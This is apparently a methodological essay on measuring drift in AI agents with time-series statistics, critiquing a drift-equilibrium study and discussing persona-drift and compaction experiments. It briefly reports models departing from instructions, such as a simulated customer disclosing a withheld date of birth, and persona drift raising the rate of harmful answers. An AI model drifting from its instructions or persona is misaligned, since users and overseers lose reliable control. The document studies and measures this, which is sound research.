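A random walk has $b = 0$. Mean reversion has $b$ between $-1$ and 0, and $b = -1$ means that the next score doesn't depend on the present one. Between $-2$ and $-1$, persistence is negative, so deviations shrink and change sign at every step. Below $-2$, they grow and change sign at every step.

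Absorbing drift also produces a negative slope. In the simple two-valued case with hazard $h$, a run at 0 rises by $hJ$ on average and a run at $J$ doesn't move. The regression line passes through both averages, so $b = -h$ and the resting level is $J$. An analyst who fitted only this line would report weak mean reversion towards $J$, the state where agents get stuck.

### Drift No More?

Dongre and colleagues used this regression to argue that drift in conversations has a stable equilibrium, contrary to the common view that small errors accumulate without limit as a conversation gets longer.

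In their first task, the eight-turn writing task, Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, each message also included a request that conflicted with those rules, starting with a slightly more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, then stronger changes of style. In a second condition, the researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6. In the paper's worked example, which has a tighter limit of 130 words, the smaller Llama model wrote 170 words at turn 2, 160 at turn 3, and 125 at turn 4 after a reminder.

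The second task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with shops and airlines. The tested models played the customer, with a fixed goal and a personal profile. In one example of drift, Dongre and colleagues show a customer giving out a date of birth despite an instruction in its profile to withhold it. Average divergence from GPT-4.1 was between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three models and did not keep growing over the conversation. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised the judge's average scores from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In some cases, drift resumed in later turns.

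To explain this, the researchers propose that each new score is the old one plus a systematic pull, plus bounded noise, minus the effect of any reminder. If the pull shrinks deviations by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each turn, they derive

$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

where $D^*$ is the equilibrium, $\epsilon$ the largest possible noise and $\bar\delta$ the average strength of the reminders. They offer the bound as an aid to interpretation, and it cannot serve as evidence for a pull, because it assumes one. It also fails for strong reminders, the case they emphasise. When $\bar\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, and a distance can't be smaller than a negative number.

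The regression provides the evidence for the pull. The table gives the fitted slopes, the resting levels and the persistence each slope implies. Spearman's correlation compares the ranks of the levels with the ranks of the changes.

| Model and condition | $b$ | Implied $\varphi$ | Resting level | $R^2$ | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, baseline | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.494 | −0.321 |
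| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.626 | −0.893 |
| Llama 70B, baseline | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.494 | −0.750 |
| Llama 70B, reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.278 | −0.536 |
| Llama 8B, baseline | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.723 | −0.893 |
| Llama 8B, reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.538 | −0.821 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the six negative slopes as a restoring force, in which the higher the divergence, the more it falls at the next turn. They checked the slopes with a bootstrap, which redraws whole conversations at random and repeats the fit, and the 95 per cent intervals for $b$ were entirely below zero. Two of their other claims do not match their table. They report that reminders consistently lowered the resting level, but the 70B model's rose from 14.8 to 15.7. They also report that the Spearman correlations were all below $-0.7$, but two of the six are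 weaker than that.

### A restoring force, or no memory?

Suppose that nothing pulls the score anywhere. It is a fixed level plus fresh noise at each turn, $D_t = m + u_t$, where the $u_t$ are independent with variance $s^2$. The change is then $u_{t+1} - u_t$, its covariance with $D_t$ is $-s^2$, and its variance is $2s^2$. The regression gives

$$b = \frac{-s^2}{s^2} = -1, \qquad \text{correlation} = \frac{-s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 \cdot 2s^2}} = -0.71, \qquad R^2 = 0.5.$$

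A high score falls at the next turn simply because the next draw is probably lower. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of $-1$, and two of those have an $R^2$ of 0.494. These fits look much more like a stable level with little memory than a gradual return to equilibrium.

The GPT-4.1 rows work as an accidental placebo test. GPT-4.1 is the reference model, so these rows compare it with itself, and there should be no drift to correct. The baseline slope is nevertheless $-0.957$, with the same $R^2$ as for the 70B model. This is also the only row of the six in which persistence lies between 0 and 1. (The size of these scores is puzzling in itself. The paper puts GPT-4.1's divergence from itself below 0.05, but the fit has a resting level of 1.8 and typical errors of 2.7.)

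The slope of $-2.444$ can't describe an equilibrium. It implies a persistence of $-1.44$, so a deviation of 1 at the first turn would alternate in sign and grow to a size of 13 by the eighth. The row with the steepest slope therefore describes the least stable process. The slope more likely comes from a zigzag in a very short series, which a reminder that lowers the score for one or two turns could easily cause.

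The paper doesn't state how many data points went into each fit, but the number can be inferred from the Spearman correlations. With seven pairs of values and no ties, this correlation must be a multiple of 1/28, and all six reported values are. For example, $-0.321$ is $-9/28$ and $-0.750$ is $-21/28$. An eight-turn series has seven changes, and the resting levels match the divergences in the writing task. Each line therefore seems to be fitted to seven points, either from one conversation or from an average over several.

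A textbook 95 per cent interval for the 70B model's baseline slope would run from about $-2.3$ to 0.2. Four of the six intervals calculated this way include zero. These intervals are rough for a series this short, and formal unit-root tests have stricter critical values.

The bootstrap doesn't establish a restoring force, because it only tests whether $b$ is below zero, and memoryless noise passes that test just as easily. Resampling conversations also can't remove a pattern they all share. In the writing task, every conversation has the same conflicting request at the same turn, and the researchers note that all the models shifted together at turn 8, when the instructions had become irreconcilable.

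The scores still stayed bounded over the turns observed, even though the requests in the writing task pushed harder each time. This is evidence against rapid, runaway drift, but it doesn't exclude slow diffusion, which noise could hide in such short runs. If the score is a random walk plus noise with twice the standard deviation of one step, the noise makes up 73 per cent of the expected variance along an eight-turn run, and the slope will be close to that of a memoryless series. In a run of 100 turns, the noise would make up only 19 per cent, and the wandering would be obvious.

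### Measurement noise looks like mean reversion

Ecologists have long used the same regression to ask whether animal populations return to a typical size. In *Census error and the detection of density dependence*, Freckleton, Watkinson and colleagues (2006) explain why counting errors bias the answer. If the observed score is $Y_t = D_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is measurement noise, the observed change is

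$$\Delta Y_t = \Delta D_t + u_{t+1} - u_t.$$

An error in measuring the level at one step is added to that level and subtracted from the change that follows. If a judge model rates one step too harshly, the drift score is too high at that step and appears to recover at the next, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Freckleton and colleagues add that counting only part of a larger population has the same effect, even if the count is perfect. A drift score that samples a small part of the agent's behaviour at each step, such as its answer to one test question, probably has this problem too.

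If measurement noise makes up a share $\lambda$ of the total variance, the estimate of a true persistence $\varphi$ tends towards $(1-\lambda)\varphi$, as Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015) report in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*. In their data on the daily moods of eight women, the share was roughly 30 to 50 per cent, depending on the person. With a share of 40 per cent, a true persistence of 0.95 is estimated as 0.57, which makes a half-life of 13.5 steps look like 1.2.

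Checking longer lags can reveal the mistake. Measurement noise reduces the autocorrelation by the same factor at every nonzero lag, so the autocorrelation drops sharply between lag 0 and lag 1 and then declines slowly.

| Lag | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi = 0.95$, 40% measurement noise | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| $\varphi = 0.57$, no measurement noise | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

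An eight-turn run has too few pairs at lag 5 for this comparison, but a log with hundreds of tool calls may well have enough. The analyst can also fit a model that contains both kinds of noise. In simulations by Schuurman and colleagues, adding a separate noise term to the mean-reverting model generally recovered the true values better than a common indirect method did, and they recommend Bayesian estimation for series of realistic length. The two kinds of noise differ only in that shocks carry over to later steps. When $\varphi$ is zero, shocks don't carry over, so no method can separate the two.

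Knape (2008), in *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data*, found a similar limit for populations. The stronger the return to equilibrium, the harder it was to estimate when the observations contained error. The difficulty disappeared when the error variance was known, which is another reason to have each agent log judged more than once.

Like persistence, measurement noise depends on the interval between observations. Schuurman and colleagues point out that an influence lasting a few minutes carries over between measurements taken every minute, but looks like measurement error in daily data.

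### Short runs lower the estimate

Even when scores are measured perfectly, the regression underestimates persistence in short runs. It compares each score with the run's own average, and a few high scores in a row raise that average. The scores around them then look low, so the run seems to return to its typical level faster than it does. Leonid Hurwicz described this bias in 1950, and Maurice Kendall and others derived approximate formulas for it soon afterwards.

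For a series of $n$ scores, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020) give the approximate bias of the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, as

$$-\frac{1+3\varphi}{n}.$$

At eight turns this bias is $-0.125$ for a score without memory and $-0.46$ for a persistence of 0.9. The estimator $r_1$ is somewhat more biased, at $-(1+4\varphi)/n$. These formulas are approximations for long series, but they are surprisingly accurate for short ones. Krone and colleagues cite a simulation of six-step series with $\varphi = 0.9$, where the bias of $r_1$ was $-0.73$ and the formula gives $-0.77$. In their own simulations, every estimator performed poorly at ten steps. They also repeat an old recommendation to use at least 50 steps.

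Collecting more runs of the same length reduces the random error but leaves the bias. Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, explains that the bias in each short series carries over to the pooled estimate, however many series there are. Economists call this Nickell bias, after Stephen Nickell, who derived its size in 1981. If each run contributes $n$ pairs of consecutive scores and the analyst subtracts each run's own average, the pooled estimate misses $\varphi$ by

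$$-\frac{1+\varphi}{n-1}\cdot\frac{A}{1-\dfrac{2\varphi A}{(1-\varphi)(n-1)}}, \qquad A = 1-\frac{1-\varphi^n}{n(1-\varphi)}.$$

The table applies both formulas to runs of eight scores, which contain seven pairs.

| True $\varphi$ | Expected estimate, one run | Expected estimate, many pooled runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1 (random walk) | 0.50 | 0.63 |

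A thousand eight-turn random walks would therefore give a slope of about $-0.37$, with a narrow confidence interval well below zero. The errors don't cancel when tasks differ. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) proves that the term causing the bias has the same sign for every $\varphi$ above $-1$, and that it doesn't depend on a run's typical level or the variance of its noise.

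In the writing task, correcting for the single-series bias raises the estimated persistence of the 70B model's baseline from $-0.05$ to about 0.12. This is still close to zero, the value for no memory, but its uncertainty is far larger than the correction.

Better corrections use simulation instead of a formula. Sørbye and colleagues simulated huge numbers of series with known persistence, for lengths from 10 to 50, and used them to infer the true value from the estimate. At 15 steps, the method corrects any estimate above 0.5 to a value close to 1. It removes nearly all of the bias, but the typical error for a single series rises slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286, because the corrected estimates scatter more. The correction is therefore most useful for averages over many runs.

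### What ecologists found with longer series

Short series and counting errors both make the return to equilibrium look stronger than it is, and ecologists have argued for decades over how much of it is real. In *Weak signals, strong debates*, Johnson (2024) fitted 26 models to each of 1,020 animal populations, with a median of 38 yearly observations. Conclusions about the long-term pull towards equilibrium depended almost entirely on the choice of model. The carry-over from one year to the next was easier to estimate, and disturbances had an average half-life of three years. Johnson notes that nearly 2,000 economic studies of whether shocks to GDP are permanent have not produced a consensus either.

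An alternative is to judge the models by their predictions. Gebreyohannes and Houlahan (2024), in *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation*, fitted models to the earlier years of data for more than 16,000 populations in 14 datasets, then predicted the later years. Two of the models let growth depend on population size, as in the regression of change on level, and two did not. No model with a pull towards equilibrium predicted significantly better than both models without one in any of the datasets. A negative slope may therefore add little to a forecast. The populations could still be mean-reverting, since a simple model can miss a complicated pull.

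The method would suit agent logs. An analyst could hold back the last part of each run and predict it in three ways: from the latest score, the run's average so far, and a weighted mixture of the two. If the mixture did no better than the average alone, there would be no sign of useful memory.

### Pooling tasks raises the estimate

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose that agents have no memory at all, but that each task has its own typical level of drift. Within a run, the scores vary independently with variance $s^2$, and the levels vary between tasks with variance $\tau^2$. Two scores from the same run share the task's level, so in pooled data their correlation is

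$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

at every lag. If $\tau^2$ is four times $s^2$, the correlation is 0.8. The regression gives a slope of $-0.2$ and a resting level equal to the average over all tasks, so agents without memory appear to correct their deviations slowly, with a half-life of three steps. The constant value across lags is the clue, because real mean reversion with $\varphi = 0.8$ would have a correlation of only 0.11 at lag 10.

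Subtracting each run's average removes the differences between levels but brings back the short-run bias. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, compared estimates with and without this subtraction, using the daily emotions of nearly 400 people. For men's positive feelings, the average persistence was 0.387 with the raw scores and 0.353 after subtracting each person's average. In their simulations, subtracting the averages generally biased persistence downwards. They still recommend it for finding out what raises or lowers persistence, such as whether a different system prompt changes $\varphi$, because the bias affects both sides of the comparison.

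If each task has several runs, the analyst can avoid this dilemma by subtracting the average score of the task's other runs at the same step, instead of the run's own average over time. This removes the task's level without using the run's later scores, so it doesn't cause Nickell bias. It also removes the effect of anything that happens to all runs at the same step, such as a scripted request at turn 8. The method fails if runs of the same task settle at different levels, for example because one agent chose a different plan at the start. Those differences remain in the data and raise the estimate again.

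### Drift that follows the latest input

An agent's score can rise and fall smoothly even if the agent has no memory, because its inputs change smoothly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this so far. It studies persona drift, in which a chatbot moves away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Persona drift differs from departure from a goal, but both are measured as one score per turn.

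The score is based on the internal activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, recorded while the models played 275 characters. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role-playing activation to the average activation of the normal assistant. A reply's position along the axis shows how assistant-like the model is at that turn. Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their usual position in conversations about coding and writing, but all three drifted away from it in emotional conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

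Lu and colleagues next predicted the position of each reply from a text embedding of the user's latest message. With 15,000 messages per model, the embedding explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in position but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the previous position.

At first sight the 10 per cent looks too low for that conclusion, since a new message that determines the position should also determine the change. But consecutive messages resemble each other. If the message explains a share $R^2$ of the position, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of $r$, the latest message explains a share

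$$\frac{R^2(1-r)^2}{2(1-rR^2)}$$

of the change. Unrelated messages would explain 27 to 39 per cent of it. With a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, this falls to the 10 per cent that the researchers found, so their two figures are compatible with a model that has no memory of its own.

They are also compatible with differences between types of conversation. If the data pool all four areas, an embedding that only distinguished therapy from coding would predict the position fairly well and the change hardly at all. Repeating the regression within each area and adding the previous position as a predictor would show how much the latest message contributes.

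Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that something does carry over from one turn to the next. They created 2,750 opening turns with different character prompts and followed each with the same 440 harmful questions. The further the opening reply was from the assistant's usual position, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The questions can't explain this, because they were the same for every opening. However, the character prompt was still in the context and could have influenced both replies directly.

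Input-driven drift can therefore look like persistence of any strength between 0 and 1. If the inputs explain 65 per cent of the variance and have a persistence of 0.9, the score has an autocorrelation of 0.59 at lag 1. That value reflects the user or the task more than the agent. It is also a poor guide to intervention, since correcting the agent's last reply would achieve little if the next message pushed it away again. If agents instead copy their own earlier mistakes, as Arike and colleagues suspect their trading agents do, removing those mistakes from the context should help.

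Users react to what the model has just written, which complicates the obvious remedy of adding the input to the regression. Bonhomme uses the term "feedback" for this influence of past outcomes on later inputs. Many standard methods for pooled data assume that there is no feedback and give biased estimates when there is. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the user's messages in advance and sending the same sequence to every run, but the conversation is then rather unnatural because the user never responds to anything the model says.

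## Unit-root and variance-ratio tests

Short random walks produce negative slopes in the regression of change on level, so a negative slope alone is poor evidence of mean reversion. Economists faced this problem in the 1970s when studying whether shocks to output or prices fade. They developed tests that compare an estimate with those from random walks of the same length.

### The Dickey-Fuller test

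David Dickey and Wayne Fuller's test uses the same regression, $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t + e_{t+1}$. The null hypothesis is a unit root, $b = 0$, and the alternative is mean reversion, $b < 0$. The analyst divides the estimated slope by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and rejects the unit root if the statistic is far enough below zero.

In an ordinary regression with 100 observations, a t-statistic below −1.66 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. That threshold is much too lenient here because the estimated slope is biased towards negative values. Enders, in *Models with Trend*, finds the right threshold by simulating 10,000 random walks of 100 steps, running the regression on each and recording the t-statistic. The average t-statistic is −1.53, and 5 per cent of them fall below −2.89. In one of Enders's examples, the estimated persistence is 0.925 with a standard error of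 0.037, which gives a t-statistic of −2.04. The Dickey-Fuller test therefore does not reject the unit root, although an ordinary t-test would.

The critical value depends on the length of the series and on what else the regression contains. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, simulated 100 million series for each of 30 lengths and summarised the results in formulas. They give these 5 per cent critical values:

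| Regression includes | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constant | −1.96 | −1.95 | −1.94 |
| Constant | −2.99 | −2.92 | −2.89 |
| Constant and trend | −3.60 | −3.50 | −3.46 |

The version without a constant has the easiest threshold to meet, but MacKinnon advises against it because its assumptions are highly unrealistic. It sets $a$ to zero, so the only mean reversion it allows for is a return to a score of exactly zero. If an agent starts near zero but keeps returning to a score of 0.3, the test can easily fail to reject a random walk. A trend term matters when the average score rises steadily, for instance because the user's requests get more extreme, since leaving it out can make mean reversion undetectable. Including an unnecessary trend term reduces the test's power.

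The test also assumes that the shocks at different steps are independent, but an agent's changes may depend on earlier ones, as when a partial repair follows a bad edit. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test adds past changes, $\Delta D_{t-1}$, $\Delta D_{t-2}$ and so on, to the regression until the remaining errors show no autocorrelation. In long series, these lags don't change the critical values. Enders recommends choosing the number of lags before looking at the unit-root result. One way is to start with many and drop those that contribute nothing. Each lag removes one observation and adds one parameter to estimate, so an eight-turn conversation can support very few.

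Dongre and colleagues' regression has the Dickey-Fuller form, so the Dickey-Fuller test applies to their slopes. If each line has seven points, the reported $R^2$ values imply t-statistics between −1.4 and −3.6. MacKinnon's simulations start at 20 observations, and extrapolating his formula to seven gives a critical value of very roughly −3.5. Only one of the six slopes, the smaller Llama model's baseline, has a t-statistic below that value, and only slightly.

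### Making stationarity the null hypothesis

Failure to reject a unit root is not evidence for a random walk. Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin point out in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root* that a null hypothesis survives unless there is strong evidence against it, so economists' frequent failure to reject unit roots could mean only that their data were not very informative. Their test, now called KPSS after their initials, has the null hypothesis that the series is stationary, meaning that it varies around a fixed level.

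The analyst subtracts the run's average from every score and adds up the deviations from the first step to step $t$. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel, so this running sum $S_t$ stays small. A random walk spends long stretches on one side of its average, and the sum grows. The test statistic is

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^2}{T^2\,\hat\omega^2},$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ is the variance of the deviations, corrected for autocorrelation. In long series, a value above 0.463 rejects stationarity at the 5 per cent level. For shorter ones, Kagalwala (2022), in *kpsstest*, provides software that computes critical values for the sample at hand. The correction for autocorrelation is the test's weak point. If it covers too few lags, a series with $\varphi = 0.95$ will often fail the test although it is stationary, and if it covers too many, the test will miss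 real random walks.

Running both tests gives four possible outcomes:

| Dickey-Fuller | KPSS | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it in an agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | Mean reversion | A random walk under heavy measurement noise |
| Does not reject | Rejects | Random walk | One large, permanent jump |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little data | Any process, if the run is short |
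| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits | One moderate, permanent jump |

No combination of Dickey-Fuller and KPSS results identifies absorbing drift. Suppose a 50-step run consists of independent scores whose level rises once, halfway through. If the rise is twice the standard deviation of the scores around their level, the Dickey-Fuller statistic is about −4.2 and the KPSS statistic, without a correction for autocorrelation, is about 2, so both tests reject their null hypotheses. If the rise is six standard deviations, the Dickey-Fuller statistic is only about −1.9, and the run would be mistaken for a random walk.

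*Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof* (Amano and van Norden, 1992) reports simulation evidence that using the two tests together may lead to fewer wrong conclusions than using unit-root tests alone. For agent logs, the main benefit is probably the third row, because it requires the analyst to report a short run as inconclusive.

### The variance ratio

A different approach is to compare changes over different numbers of steps:

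$$VR(q) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D_{t+q}-D_t)}{q\,\mathrm{Var}(D_{t+1}-D_t)}.$$

In a random walk, a change over $q$ steps is the sum of $q$ independent shocks, so the ratio is 1 for every $q$. In a mean-reverting series, later steps undo part of each change. Once the effect of the starting score has faded, the variance of a $q$-step change is proportional to $1-\varphi^q$, which gives

$$VR(q) = \frac{1-\varphi^q}{q(1-\varphi)}.$$

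For $\varphi = 0.8$ and $q = 10$, the variance ratio is 0.45. A ratio above 1 means that changes tend to continue in the same direction.

Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay turned the ratio into a formal test in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*. They strongly rejected the random walk for weekly American stock returns from 1962 to 1985, but warned that the result did not support mean reversion either. In a random walk with $n$ one-step changes, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

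$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2q-1)(q-1)}{3qn}}.$$

For $q = 10$ in a 50-step run, the standard error is 0.48, so a ratio of 0.45 is a little more than one standard error below 1. Averaging over 20 independent runs reduces the standard error to 0.11, which puts the same ratio five standard errors below 1. Lo and MacKinlay also derived a version of the test for shocks whose size varies over time. Analysts will often need it for agent logs, since an agent may read files for 20 steps and then change many of them at once.

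Measurement noise lowers the ratio, because an error at one step disappears at the next. If the noise has variance $\rho^2$ and the random walk's shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{q\sigma^2+2\rho^2}{q(\sigma^2+2\rho^2)}.$$

With noise as large as the steps, the variance ratio is 0.40 at $q = 10$. The noisy random walk therefore looks more mean-reverting than a real mean-reverting process with $\varphi = 0.8$. Larger values of $q$ help separate these two processes, but they don't help recognise a jump. The last row of the table is for a 50-step run that jumps once, in the middle, by six times the standard deviation of its noise.

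| $q$ | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean reversion, $\varphi = 0.8$ | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Random walk with noise | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| One jump with noise | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The ratio for mean reversion keeps falling towards zero, while the ratio for the noisy random walk levels off at one third. The noisy jump is almost indistinguishable from the noisy random walk at every $q$, given how uncertain these ratios are in a single run.

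Without noise, a permanent jump gives a ratio of about 1, as long as the jump isn't too close to either end of the run. A jump after step 8 of a 50-step run gives 0.98 at $q = 10$, and a jump in the middle gives 1.2 (both calculated without subtracting the average change). If the jump comes after step 2, only two of the ten-step changes include it, and the ratio drops to 0.25. An agent that went permanently wrong almost at once would therefore appear strongly mean-reverting. A plot of the run shows the jump and when it happened, so it's worth looking at one before reporting a variance ratio.

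### Power, and why finer steps add little

The power of a test is the chance that it rejects a false null hypothesis. Enders simulated 10,000 mean-reverting series of 100 observations for each of four values of $\varphi$ and counted how often the Dickey-Fuller test rejected the unit root at the 5 per cent level. The last column is for a variant by Graham Elliott, Thomas Rothenberg and James Stock, which estimates the typical level more precisely.

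| True $\varphi$ | Dickey-Fuller | Elliott-Rothenberg-Stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| 0.90 | 33.1% | 79.0% |
| 0.95 | 12.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.99 | 5.8% | 11.1% |

At $\varphi = 0.99$ the standard test is nearly worthless, because it rejects about as often as the 5 per cent expected by chance. The variant is clearly better, but it assumes that the series starts close to its typical level. A drift score that starts at zero and climbs to a typical level of 0.4 violates this assumption, and Enders notes that dropping the assumption reduces the variant's power.

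For shorter series, the power depends mostly on the product $T(1-\varphi)$, which measures the length of the run relative to the agent's memory. A 50-step run with $\varphi = 0.9$ and a 25-step run with $\varphi = 0.8$ have the same product as a 100-step run with $\varphi = 0.95$, so their power should also be around 13 per cent. At $\varphi = 0.8$ the half-life is about three steps, so even fairly quick mean reversion would go undetected in most 25-step runs.

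Dividing a run into smaller steps adds observations but may add little power. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller calculated the power of several tests for series that cover a fixed span of time but contain different numbers of observations. Over a substantial range of parameter values, power depended more on the span than on the number of observations.

The reason is that persistence rises as steps get shorter. Suppose a trading agent's log has 25 quarters with $\varphi = 0.8$ and ten tool calls per quarter. Scoring every call gives 250 observations, but persistence per call is $0.8^{1/10} = 0.978$. The product $T(1-\varphi)$ rises only from 5.0 to 5.5, because the agent has had no more time to return to its typical level. Perron and Shiller found that a test based on streaks of rises and falls even lost power rapidly once the observations became too frequent. If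 the judge's error is as large for each call as for each quarter, measurement noise also grows relative to the real changes.

Finer steps still help show when something happened, such as which tool call preceded a jump, but testing for slow mean reversion requires longer runs or more of them. Enders points out that when $\varphi$ is close to 1, a random walk and a mean-reverting model give almost the same short-run forecasts. The distinction therefore matters little for predicting the next five steps, but it does matter for extrapolating from step 30 to step 300.

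### Reminders, context summaries and other breaks

Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that a single change of level can keep the Dickey-Fuller test from detecting mean reversion. If scores vary around 0.1 in the first half of a run and around 0.6 in the second, low scores mostly follow low scores and high scores mostly follow high ones, so the regression estimates high persistence. In Enders's simulated example, a series of 100 observations with $\varphi = 0.5$ changes level halfway through. Its autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.95, and its Dickey-Fuller statistic is −1.71, so the test fails to reject the unit root.

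Perron solves this by adding two variables to the regression. One is 1 only at the first step after the break, and the other is 1 at that step and all later ones. They let both hypotheses include the break, as a single jump in a random walk or a move to a new level in a mean-reverting series. The critical value depends on where in the run the break falls, and is −3.76 for a break near the middle. In Enders's example, the estimated persistence drops to 0.48 and the t-statistic to −6.01, so the test now correctly rejects the unit root. When Perron applied the method to American economic data with a break at the 1929 crash, it rejected most of the unit roots that earlier researchers had reported.

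Perron's test requires the analyst to know the break date in advance. Searching the data for the most convincing date makes false rejections more likely and requires stricter critical values. Agent researchers have an advantage over economists here, because the log records when an operator sent a reminder or when the software replaced the agent's history with a summary. But they don't know when an agent enters an absorbing state. Even with the right date, the test only estimates the persistence around the two levels. An agent that goes wrong at step 25 and stays wrong would count as stationary around a break, although the break is the drift the researcher wanted to detect.

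Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such breaks in *CONTEXTECHO* by comparing persona drift before and after compaction, the step in which a coding agent's software condenses a long history to free up context. They collected 57 real sessions from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. At up to dozens of points in a session, they copied the context, asked a model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). The drift score is the rating after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the rating after the real session.

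Over 169 compactions, the drift score of Claude Sonnet 5 changed by −0.03 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.019. The researchers had decided in advance to treat changes within ±0.08 as negligible. None of the 57 sessions showed a visible trend or a jump at a compaction. The sessions differed from the first checkpoint onwards, with averages from −0.13 to 0.36. Scores declined slightly over time.

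This is good evidence that compaction doesn't shift persona drift in one direction, but an average near zero could also come from upward shifts in some sessions and downward shifts in others. If the compactions were independent, the reported interval would imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 for individual changes. Some of that is certainly noise from sampling the answers. Any remainder would be breaks large enough to mislead a unit-root test on a single session. Comparing this spread with the spread in answers to repeated questions at the same checkpoint would show how much remains beyond the noise.

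A session can contain a break near its start. In one session that Ding and colleagues sampled more densely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a drift score of 0.04 at steps 1 and 5, 0.68 at step 25, and between 0.60 and 1.00 at every later measurement up to step 1,500. This looks like a quick move to a new level rather than slow diffusion. An analyst could drop the first 25 steps before running a unit-root test.

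A reminder shifted the level far more than compaction did. The researchers inserted a short exchange telling the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, followed by an example of a very brief answer. In ten sessions, the average rating was 2.91 with this exchange and 1.54 without it, and the ratings were still near the maximum about 100 messages later. The large effect is unsurprising because the reminder nearly gives the model the answers to the test questions, but it shows that one short exchange can cause a lasting break. Any later test on the log would have to allow for this break.

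Ding and colleagues used bootstrap intervals and permutation tests rather than unit-root tests. Each session had ten regular checkpoints, which would be too few for a Dickey-Fuller test on one session. The tested models read sessions that other models had written, and their answers were never added to those sessions. The experiment therefore measures how a model reacts to a given history, but not how an agent's own mistakes could persist by feeding back into its later work.

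### Limited scales and noisy scores

Giuseppe Cavaliere and Fang Xu studied unit-root tests for series with a minimum and a maximum. The standard tests reject the unit root too often for these series because the effect of the limits resembles a pull towards a typical level.

Whether this matters depends on how far the score can move during the run. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random walk that starts in the middle and has steps of standard deviation 0.02 typically moves 0.14 in 50 steps and rarely reaches either end. Most drift scores start close to 0, though, where the lower limit affects them immediately. The analyst can replace the published critical values with simulated ones by generating thousands of random walks with the same starting score, step size and length as the real runs, keeping them between 0 and 1, and applying the test to each. The result depends on whether a simulated walk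 that hits a limit stays there or bounces back, so it's worth trying both. Simulation doesn't help with pass/fail scores, which have no intermediate values.

Measurement noise also causes false rejections. In 1989 William Schwert found them in simulations of random walks whose changes partly reverse at the next step, the pattern that noise in the score produces. Enders explains that the augmented test can in principle correct for this, but may need many lags. If the noise is as large as the random walk's steps, each lag has 0.38 times the weight of the previous lag, and three lags capture most of the effect. If the noise is twice as large as the steps, the factor is 0.61, and the weights take six lags to fall to 5 per cent. A common rule limits the number of lags to the cube root of the number of observations, which allows only three in a 50-step run. Averaging repeated scores of each log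 is likely to help more than adding lags.

### Pooling many short runs

Tests on panels, as economists call collections of parallel series, combine the evidence from many runs. Richard Harris and Elias Tzavalis designed one in 1999 for short series. It assumes that all runs have the same persistence, subtracts each run's average and fits a single regression. If every run is a random walk with $n$ pairs of consecutive scores, Nickell bias centres the estimate of $\varphi$ on

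$$1-\frac{3}{n+1}.$$

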